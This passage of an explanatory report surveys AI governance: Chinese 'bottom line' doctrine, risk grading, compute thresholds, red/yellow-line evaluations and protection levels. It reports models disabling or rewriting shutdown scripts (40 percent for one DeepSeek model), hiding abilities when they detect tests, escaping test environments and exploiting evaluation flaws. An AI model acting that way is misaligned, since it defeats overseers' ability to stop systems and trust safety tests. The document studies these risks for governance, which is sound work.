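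The two kinds of limit therefore need different institutions. The state enforces a red line by looking for an offender, but to hold a bottom line it has to put somebody in charge of the whole port before anything goes wrong, with power to require manual controls and spare staff that no single company would pay for.

### What the AI Safety Governance Framework tries to preserve

The Framework contains the clearest Chinese list of what must survive. TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and released it in September 2026.

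Principle 1.1 begins with tolerance. It encourages innovation and calls for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can try new products and correct mistakes. It then calls for strict observance of the security bottom line and timely measures against risks that harm any of the following:

- the public's lawful rights and interests
- the public interest of society
- national security
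- human survival and development

TC260 does not rank these four. In the paragraph above them, it calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", which looks odd beside a commitment to hold a bottom line at any cost. The two can fit together if development is the thing to maximise and the bottom line is a constraint:

maximise D, subject to Sᵢ ≥ mᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

D is development, Sᵢ is how well a policy protects each of the four things, and mᵢ is the minimum acceptable protection for each. The principle doesn't specify a value for any mᵢ, so an official can follow the text and still approve almost anything by setting them all low, or block almost anything by setting them high.

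Principle 1.5 is narrower and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to "ensure AI always remains under human control" (literal translation). Most of this wording comes from Xi's July speech, as quoted by Xinhua. That gives the principle political weight but adds no precision, because an engineer can't use a phrase written for a speech to determine when control has ended.

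In a box in the chapter on risks, TC260 describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that hid their abilities after noticing a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to direct a system, their ability to interrupt it, and the validity of safety tests. An engineer could work with these three properties, but each would need a measure and a pass mark before anyone could say that a particular system had fallen below the line.

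The principle on loss of control dates from version 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) summarises a commentary explaining the principle, written by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and published on the Cyberspace Administration's website. Wang called the principle a "major leap" because the central aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He described the bottom line as national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

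Wang's list includes social stability, where version 3.0 lists the public's rights and the public interest. The difference could matter a good deal, because Chinese authorities generally treat stability as the absence of unrest and judge it themselves, while people can at least try to assert their rights. But a researcher's interpretation of one version is weak evidence that policy changed in the next, and an official could easily read "public interest" to include stability.

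### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, *中国网信*. His ministry handles counterintelligence, state security and surveillance at home and abroad, work that Greitens (2025) places at the centre of Xi's approach to governance. Chen opens by pledging to follow the holistic approach to national security and quotes Xi on keeping the initiative in both developing and governing AI, as Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) shows. China, he writes, must seize its opportunities but also recognise the risks and "hold the bottom line" (守牢底线). He then describes six risks, which the finance site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) sets out at length:

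1. AI affects political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism cheaply.
2. AI transforms cyberattack and defence. Chen cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can now find flaws in bulk and link them together automatically.
3. AI makes spying and leaks easier. Foreign agencies collect and analyse data on a large scale, and Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign products. Chen also criticises open-source agents such as the popular "lobster", whose control over a user's device an outsider can hijack.
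4. Some countries use their lead to shut others out, through entity lists, technology controls, control of industry standards and closed models.
5. AI strains the government of society. Opaque algorithms can amplify bias, nobody knows who answers for an automated decision, and the law lags behind.
6. AI changes warfare. Chen says it moved from a supporting role to a key one in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

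Political security comes first, as it did in April, when Chen listed foreign-backed subversion first among six general threats in the Party journal *Qiushi*, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). The order probably reflects doctrine, which treats political security as the foundation, more than any estimate of likelihood. Chen says that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026 and that models there processed over 140 trillion tokens a day, but these figures cover all use and don't measure how much of it is hostile, so they don't settle whether the order reflects likelihood.

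Chen worries about what people, above all foreigners, do with AI. None of his six risks is an AI system escaping human control, a danger to which TC260 devotes a whole principle. His fourth risk is that China will have too little AI. This fits Rao's (2026) observation, in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, that Beijing issued its warnings while dismissing American appeals to slow down.

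Chen's remedies are mostly administrative. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also wants more research on where AI is heading and on its basic science, chips and software. He calls for faster work on laws covering research, development, use and oversight, and for international rules free of "hegemonism and technological barriers". The platform applies bottom-line thinking, and the laws could one day contain minimum standards. But the proposals, as the newspaper reports them, include no level of danger at which an official would have to stop a system.

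### The objection that the line is too broad

Across these texts, one word covers five things officials are asked to protect: the political system, public order, individual rights, technological independence and the human species. Critics can fairly object that a limit this broad neither guides officials nor restrains them. It guides them only if it helps them choose when two of its aims conflict, and it restrains them only if some decision would clearly violate it.

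Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular Chinese model sometimes disables its own off switch. Publishing the finding would serve human control by letting other laboratories check their systems. It might also alarm the public, embarrass a leading company and give hostile commentators something to use. One official could cite the bottom line to order publication, another could cite it to suppress the finding, and the text wouldn't show that either was wrong. The doctrine's ranking of political security might settle the dispute, but in favour of suppression. A government concerned for its own survival also has every reason to want humanity to survive, but a loss of control may be years away, so the more immediate threat of a rumour may take priority.

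Defenders of broad wording can point out that narrow lists have quickly become outdated. TC260 replaced its first Framework after only a year because AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to the version 2.0 preface cited by Jiang. A bottom line limited to the dangers known in 2024 might have missed agents that break out of their test environments. On this view, the general text establishes what matters, and more specific rules supply details that officials can revise as the technology changes.

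Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends that division of labour in *Legal Daily*'s *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He wants China to keep legislating field by field and to write a single AI law only when it understands the technology and the industry well enough. Until then, he says, officials should keep to bottom-line thinking and make full use of existing laws. He argues that a general law that tries to cover everything risks becoming a set of empty principles. This is a problem for anyone defending breadth, because if he is right, the bottom line depends almost entirely on the specific rules.

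### A test case: the court's rule on deepfakes

The Supreme People's Court set out two such rules in an opinion on AI disputes issued on 7 September 2026. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (2026), explains them. Anyone who creates a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent, and uses or publishes it, infringes that person's rights. The provider of a generative AI service is liable for the damage if the service produces content that harms someone's reputation or privacy and the provider fails to act promptly once the victim gives notice.

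The rule adds the detail promised in the reply, turning "the public's lawful rights" into a minimum standard that a company can follow. A judge can establish whether there was consent, when the notice arrived and what the provider did next. Some of the opinion is vaguer. Courts must also weigh how autonomous and transparent a system is, and Zou expects those terms to become clear only as cases accumulate.

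The same test can be applied to human control, where the nearest binding text is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, but it sets no standard that a developer could violate. The amended law does carry heavier fines, up to 10 million yuan for a network operator and 1 million for the staff directly responsible, but only where the operator neglected its legal duties and caused especially grave harm to cybersecurity. The companies at the imaginary port would not be fined because they neglected no legal duty.

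The reply therefore holds for harms that courts and censors already understand. The deepfake rule covers harm to individuals, and the content rules for chatbots, with their sample questions and pass rates, cover political security. Detailed rules on loss of control are still to come. On 3 November 2026, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) from the news portal 凤凰网, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was speeding up AI legislation. It would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, with regular reviews to remove outdated clauses. Developers would also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. That duty might settle the case of the model with the faulty off switch, depending on who receives the disclosures.

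Even a complete set of such rules would answer only half of the objection. The court's opinion and the fines restrain companies and private individuals, but an official who invokes the bottom line to suppress a safety finding would not break any of these rules.

### American and European equivalents

American and European lawmakers rarely write "bottom line", but they use all three of the ideas behind it. The closest American counterpart comes from emergency planning and has little to do with AI. In 2007 President George W. Bush issued a directive on keeping the government running through a catastrophe. It listed eight national essential functions, starting with the continued working of constitutional government and its three separate branches. Later planners kept the list. Like Chen's, it puts the political system first, but it protects a constitution under which the governing party can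 lose power. It is also worst-case planning, because each agency has to prepare backup sites, successors and records.

The United States sets minimum standards of conduct for government agencies that use high-impact AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget gave civilian agencies a year to adopt its version of these standards or stop using the systems, unless they obtained a waiver.

The European Union's AI Act protects about as broad a range of things as TC260's list. Article 1 names health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The Act then turns part of that list into engineering requirements. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. This is more exact than "under human control", but it would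 not have helped the port, where stopping was itself the disaster. EU rules, like Chinese ones, can set a requirement that suits one machine but overlooks the condition of the whole system.

Europe differs most in having a bottom line that binds governments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights for security and other reasons, but every limit must respect the "essence" of the right. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in 2015 in *Schrems*, a case about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States. It held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of people's messages compromises the essence of privacy, and it struck down the agreement that had allowed the transfers. Chinese courts cannot annul a security law on such grounds, and European judges seldom do. They usually ask whether a measure is proportionate, which requires the weighing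 of interests that a bottom line is supposed to rule out.

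## How technologies are graded and tested for risk

No regulator can examine every AI model, gene-editing project and quantum laboratory as closely as the most dangerous ones deserve. Officials therefore use differentiated evaluation, in which technologies that could do more harm are assessed more deeply and more often. The evaluation has four steps.

1. Officials sort technologies by a fact that is cheap to establish, such as the field, the intended use or the training compute, and set aside those that need no closer look.
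2. They grade the rest by how likely and how serious the harm would be.
3. Testers find out what each technology can actually do, in as much depth as its grade calls for.
4. They test again when the technology or its use changes.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, grades biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk, depending on the harm it could do to public health, industry, farming and the environment. Biologists usually know in advance that a virus they plan to study is dangerous, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after customers have used it for months. The early steps of grading therefore involve more guesswork for AI, and assessing its risk depends more on testing.

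### The Framework's grading rules

TC260 begins its AI Safety Governance Framework by sorting risks into three types, all of which can be present in one product. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, for example when a model invents facts. Application risks come from use and misuse, for example when a factory robot injures someone. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and the committee includes escape from human control here.

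In principle 1.2 of version 3.0, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity calls for grading risks by what people use a system for ("application scenario"), how much it can do by itself ("level of intelligence") and how widely it is used ("scale of use"), with countermeasures to match. The Chinese list ends with 等, roughly "and so on", so officials can add other criteria.

The committee had already used these three criteria in version 2.0, which is also the source of the levels given here. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards office in China, lists five levels, the lowest three being low, moderate and considerable. Version 1.0 included only the general idea of grading AI systems. The method was still something of a trial in 2025, since the official announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance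 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, includes the phrase "exploring risk grading methods".

A draft national standard on AI applications also has five levels. China Briefing, a business publication, translates them as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. Under the draft, an assessor judges the probability and severity of each risk, across areas that range from computer systems and the physical world to cognition and ethics. The highest level then applies to the whole system:

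overall level = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

Each L is the level of one risk. Using the maximum prevents four trivial risks from hiding a catastrophic one, as an average would. But it also makes grades creep upwards, because the more risks an assessor thinks of, the more likely it is that one will score high.

### Grading a chatbot and a power grid agent

Two hypothetical systems show how the criteria work. A parcel company runs a chatbot that tells customers where their deliveries are but cannot change anything. A regional electricity company gives an AI agent access to the software that opens and closes switches at its substations, and the agent plans its own steps.

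| | Parcel chatbot | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Deliveries; a wrong answer wastes a customer's afternoon | Electricity supply; a wrong action could black out a hospital |
| Level of intelligence | Looks up records and answers questions | Plans and carries out tasks with many steps |
| Scale of use | 20 million customers | 12 engineers, serving 3 million households |
| Likely level | Low | Major or extraordinarily major |

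Scale is an awkward criterion because it depends on who is counted. If assessors count users, the chatbot is more than a million times larger than the agent, even though the agent is more dangerous. Counting the people a failure would harm makes more sense, but a company that wants a low grade has a reason to count the engineers who use the agent instead.

European rules treat these two cases in much the same way. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also defines risk as probability combined with severity, and it lists customer service chatbots among the applications with minimal rules or none. The AI Act classes safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. The hard cases are in between, and a product can quickly become one. If the parcel company lets its chatbot issue refunds and redirect deliveries, a thief who tricks it can steal goods, so the old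 grade no longer holds even though the model and the customers are the same.

### Sorting by training compute: the US outbound investment rule

Grading a system by scenario requires knowing how people will use it. An American fund buying a stake in a Chinese start-up often doesn't know this, and the start-up may not either. The US Treasury needed a test that an investment lawyer could apply before signing, and for AI it relied partly on training compute.

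The US Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers American investment in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, quantum technology or semiconductors. The rule forbids some deals, requires investors to report others within 30 days of closing, and does not restrict the rest.

| | AI | Quantum technology |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data; systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Quantum computers and their critical components; sensors for military, intelligence or surveillance use; networks for linking quantum computers or for secure communication |
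| Notifiable | Other models trained with more than 10²³ operations; systems with a possible but not exclusive military or surveillance design; systems for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | None |
| Untouched | Everything else | Everything else |

The prohibited class is a red line on transferring money and the expertise that investors bring with it. The notifiable class is rather like a yellow line, since the deal goes ahead but the government learns of it. The compute threshold is lower for biology out of concern that a specialised model could help design a pathogen with far less compute than a general chatbot needs.

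Quantum technology has no middle category and no numerical threshold. The Treasury had no measure as convenient as training compute, so a small teaching machine falls under the same ban as a computer that might one day break encryption. This is crude, but an investor can tell fairly easily whether a company builds quantum computers. It is harder to check from outside how much compute a company used to train a model, because companies keep that secret. The Treasury holds investors responsible for what they would have learned from a reasonable inquiry, so a fund can't protect itself by not asking.

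Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, adding fields such as hypersonic weapons, and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

### The European and American thresholds

The European Union also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but for a different purpose. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can contest the presumption, but it has to show that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users.

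California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's technology department reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

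The gap between the two figures is easy to illustrate with the standard formula for training compute. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations

In Europe, that model is presumed to carry systemic risk. If a Chinese company built it, Americans are barred from investing in that company. California and New York do not classify it as a frontier model.

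In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell into this gap. They had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some were at the frontier when they came out. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

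When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. The compute figures come from Anthropic, which has something to gain from looking efficient. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, so he was arguing for more regulation of his own company's products.

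The disclosure weakens the American threshold but doesn't make it useless. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold. California treats a company as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds it. The company must then publish a safety framework, but duties tied to a particular frontier model, such as a report at release, don't apply to its models below the threshold.

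### How long a lower threshold would last

Moving the line to 10²⁵ would catch the invented model, but only for a time. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of r each year. After t years, a model that once took C₀ operations takes:

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, the tenfold drop takes about 15 months. Legislatures seldom revise a statute that fast, which is an argument for the European arrangement, where the Commission can change the threshold itself. A lower threshold also covers weak models. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and much smaller models now surpass it.

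On LessWrong, backslashN sees a larger problem for proposed international AI agreements that rely on monitoring every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less compute than everyone assumed, smaller clusters outside the agreement might be enough to train a dangerous model.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 14,500 of these chips 100 days, and an inspector could hardly overlook a building that holds them. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 2,900 chips for the same period, which a mid-sized company could rent. Compute monitoring still works at the frontier, but an agreement based on it would need a threshold that falls over time and, before long, some other measure.

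One candidate is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For N tokens, with p(tᵢ) the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂) + … + ln p(t_N)]

A loss of 2 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

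Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects the improvement when a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. But as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become a much better hacker while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Laboratories would also have to measure loss on the same text for their numbers to be comparable. Somebody has to test directly for an ability as specific as helping with a weapon.

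### Yellow lines, red lines and three zones

The most developed Chinese method for doing so is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary for companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published the first version in July 2025 and version 2.0 on 19 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

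The framework puts two lines on each kind of danger. Red lines mark outcomes that nobody should accept. Yellow lines are early-warning indicators, abilities that a tester can detect before any harm occurs. The lines create three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the model in the ordinary way and keep watching it.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over release.
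- In the red zone, it should suspend development, release or both.

To grade a model's risk, testers start with a harmful scenario, identify the ability it most depends on to succeed, and measure that ability. For a biological attack, this might be the ability to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common design in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's contribution, often called uplift.

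Trials that measure how much a model helps novices need many participants. If 12 out of 100 novices succeed without the model and 20 out of 100 succeed with it, the measured uplift is 8 percentage points. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +18, so the model could be harmless or quite dangerous.

Besides a model's ability, the Shanghai method covers the deployment environment (where and under what controls the model runs) and the threat source (who or what could set off the harm). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote this companion text with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models. It adds a fourth factor, society's resilience, which includes whether companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders. A model crosses the threshold when the first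 three factors together exceed what society can absorb.

They also argue that an open-weight model should reach the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A skilled team can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and republish it for people who could never have removed them themselves. This is sensible, but it makes the lines harder to check. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a model could change zones because a country improved its hospitals.

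A yellow line also has to be far enough below the red one. If an ability grows by g points a month, testers return every T months, and new safeguards take S months to install, the gap between the lines should be at least:

gap ≥ g × (T + S)

If a model gains 3 points a month, is tested every four months and needs two months for safeguards, the gap has to be at least 18 points. If it is smaller, the model can go from green to red before anyone has acted on the warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks differ in risk tiers, thresholds, frequency of testing and the size of such buffers.

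### Results from 2025 and 2026

Shanghai AI Laboratory first applied the lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). It tested recent models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line.

Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, because they changed people's minds effectively. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in it for deception and self-replication. No model was in it for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said they needed more detailed work to be sure. The models are now more than a year old, and the laboratory's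 cyberattack results in particular do not show what current systems can do.

The laboratory's latest technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5, February 2026), includes harder cyberattack scenarios and an experiment in which language models try to persuade each other. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong while it expands its own memory and set of tools. This addition is useful because mis-evolution can happen without any change to the model's parameters, so a developer who retests only after retraining would miss it. The update covers five areas but omits biological and chemical risks and collusion, so the 2025 result on biology remains uncertain.

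Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, provides more recent numbers. DeepSeek commissioned the work but had no say in the tests or the findings. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol. It also tested the model with and without extra guardrails, which are outside filters that a company can put around a model.

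The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help troubleshoot laboratory work, the sort of bottleneck that a yellow line should cover. It rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

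Its safety scores also fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its defences. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the area.

DeepSeek has since adopted its own grading scheme, described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). L1 models are weaker in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight models. L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight models but are weaker than the strongest closed models, and L3 models reach the level of the strongest closed models. An L3 model can be released only if it stays below the red lines by a sufficient safety margin.

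Based on Concordia's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been placed in L1, the lowest tier, even though it resisted shutdown in two out of five cases. The tiers measure a model's capabilities, so they don't capture its tendency to rewrite the shutdown script. Developers have to rely on the separate safety assessment that L1 models must also pass to catch it.

Another weakness of grading against rivals is that the standard rises whenever a competitor releases something stronger, so a model graded L2 in spring can be L1 by autumn with the same abilities. The usual defence is that a release adds little danger if criminals can already get something as good. Tse and colleagues accept much of this argument but warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. Fixed red lines are meant to prevent this buildup, but they can do so only if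 evaluators compare each model with the lines as well as with its competitors.

### Testing again after a change

A grade describes one version of a technology in one setting. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend new tests of the affected parts whenever a developer makes a material change to any of the following:

- the training data
- the training that follows pretraining
- the model's architecture
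- the tools it can use, or its abilities as an agent
- the way it is released

The parcel chatbot's new power to issue refunds would count under the fourth item, but a spelling correction in its greeting would not. Most real updates fall somewhere in between. A developer that retested everything after every small update would release very little, but one that decides for itself which updates are "material" can avoid a test it expects to fail.

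Version 3.0 of the Framework takes a similar approach. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write it, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that testers should adjust the content and scope of tests as the technology develops. Systems would be assessed regularly throughout their lives, with emergency tests after an incident. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. In the same article, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said that routine professional testing was still missing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails.

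Open-weight models make the fourth step of differentiated evaluation much harder, because outsiders change the models without telling the developer. The only remedy is to test for those changes before release. Testers act as attackers, retraining the model on harmful examples, editing its parameters and measuring the worst version they can produce. Ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum that a determined attacker could get out of the model.

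### What a passed test shows

A failed safety test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Designing a working cyberattack shows that a model has the ability, whereas not designing one could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester prompted it poorly, or that the model held back.

Even a perfect score leaves room for harm. Suppose that a model misbehaves at random in a fraction p of cases and behaves well in all n test runs. The highest p that still had a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record satisfies:

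(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test runs with no misbehavior, an agent's true rate of misbehavior could still be 0.3 percent. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day could misbehave 3,000 times a day. That might be tolerable for the parcel chatbot, but the electricity company would need far more test runs, or a physical barrier that makes the agent's mistakes harmless.

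This calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does at work. Some models can tell the two apart and change their behaviour, according to the international report's findings as summarised by Vietnam Investment Review. If a model recognises a test in a fraction a of runs and always behaves well in those, the tester measures:

measured rate = (1 − a) × p

If a model recognises 80 percent of its tests and never shows the tested behaviour in those, a measured rate of 1 percent means a true rate of 5 percent. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

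Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario might rewrite a shutdown script as if it were solving a puzzle with nothing at stake. Concordia found frequent signs that DeepSeek's model recognised the tests, including on a shutdown benchmark, and advises care with those results. The 40 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low. It still shows that the model can rewrite the script and sometimes will, which is enough to justify a safeguard that works whether or not the model complies.

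Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic, reading the model's logs for remarks about being tested, and looking for cheating. Concordia, for example, found the model searching for answers or exploiting flaws in the test environment. Testers with access to the model's parameters can also study its internal states, which may show that it recognized a test even when its answers give no sign of this.

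The DeepSeek assessment, which Concordia ran entirely through the model's online interface, did not include that last method. The same month, Tse and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the assessment, published a stricter standard, under which audits of open-weight models need full access to the weights and testing after hostile retraining is "a necessary step". By that standard, the most detailed recent test of a leading Chinese open-weight model was incomplete, because it covered the version DeepSeek serves to its customers but not what an attacker could make by retraining the downloadable weights.

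## How protection is matched to risk

Differentiated defence attaches a set of required safeguards to each grade, because grading alone provides no protection. A higher grade normally keeps the safeguards of the grade below and adds more.

A hypothetical ministry with 1,000 computer systems shows why governments match protection to risk. A breach of any of its 10 critical systems would do 1,000 units of damage, while a breach of any of the other 990 would do 1 unit. Basic safeguards cost 1 unit per system and leave each system with a 5 percent chance of a breach each year. Strong safeguards cost 20 units per system and reduce that chance to 0.5 percent.

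| Policy | Cost of safeguards | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards everywhere | 1,000 | about 550 |
| Strong safeguards everywhere | 20,000 | about 55 |
| Strong for the critical ten, basic for the rest | 1,190 | about 100 |

Uniform basic protection leaves the ten critical systems exposed, and uniform strong protection spends heavily on systems that matter little. The mixed policy avoids both problems, but it depends on officials grading the systems correctly. If they put one critical system in the ordinary grade, the expected damage rises by 45 units, or nearly half.

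### China's multi-level protection scheme

China has run a policy of this kind for its computer networks since 2007. The police administer the multi-level protection scheme (等级保护), and the Cybersecurity Law makes it compulsory for network operators. Under the national grading standard, GB/T 22240-2020, an operator works out whom a failure would harm and how badly, then reads off a level from 1 to 5:

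| Who or what suffers | Ordinary damage | Serious damage | Especially serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and interests of citizens and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The operator does this once for the information in the system and once for the service it provides, and the higher result counts.

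A large hospital's records and prescription system belongs at Level 3, because a failure would halt treatment for thousands of people and seriously damage the public interest. In 2011, China's health ministry told top-ranked hospitals to put their core systems at Level 3 or above. The control system for a provincial power grid belongs at Level 4, because a long blackout would do especially serious damage to public order.

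The level in the table also depends on who or what is harmed. Serious damage is rated Level 2 if it affects individuals and Level 4 if it affects national security. Harm to individuals is never rated above Level 2, however badly a leak of medical records hurts the patients, so the hospital gets stronger protection only because the public as a whole depends on it.

Safeguards build up with each level. For backups, a Level 1 system needs a local copy of its data. At Level 2 the operator must also send important data to another site in regular batches, and at Level 3 it must do so in real time. A Level 4 system needs a second site that can take over the service immediately. Level 3 also requires two-factor login and a yearly test by an approved outside body. Operators must register systems at Level 2 and above with the police, and outside experts review the chosen level, which makes it harder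 to save money by choosing a low one.

The scheme considers only how bad a failure would be and ignores how likely it is. The grade reflects the harm that would follow if someone damaged the system or stole its data, so it leaves out harm the system causes without an intruder. For example, an AI agent can cut power to a hospital while running exactly as its engineers installed it.

### Data and biotechnology research

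The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, has three classes, like the Biosecurity Law.

| | Data | Biotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | *General*: ordinary security duties | *Low risk*: the institution's ordinary safety duties |
| Middle | *Important*: a named person in charge, regular risk assessments sent to regulators, official review before export | *Medium risk*: only organisations legally established in China may do it, with official approval or registration, a risk assessment and an emergency plan |
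| Highest | *Core*: stricter controls, with fines of up to 10 million yuan | *High risk*: the same main duties as medium risk |

Core data bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Ministries and regions draw up catalogues of important data, so a company can sometimes look up its duties without judging the risk itself. In biology, the law leaves more to later rules. It covers high- and medium-risk research in one article and does not specify which needs approval and which needs only registration.

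The data rules keep valuable data from outsiders, while the biology rules protect people outside the laboratory from the work done inside it. An advanced AI model needs both kinds of protection, because someone may try to steal its weights and the model may do harm even if nobody steals them.

### Protecting model weights from theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security against the theft of model weights, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last.

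| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
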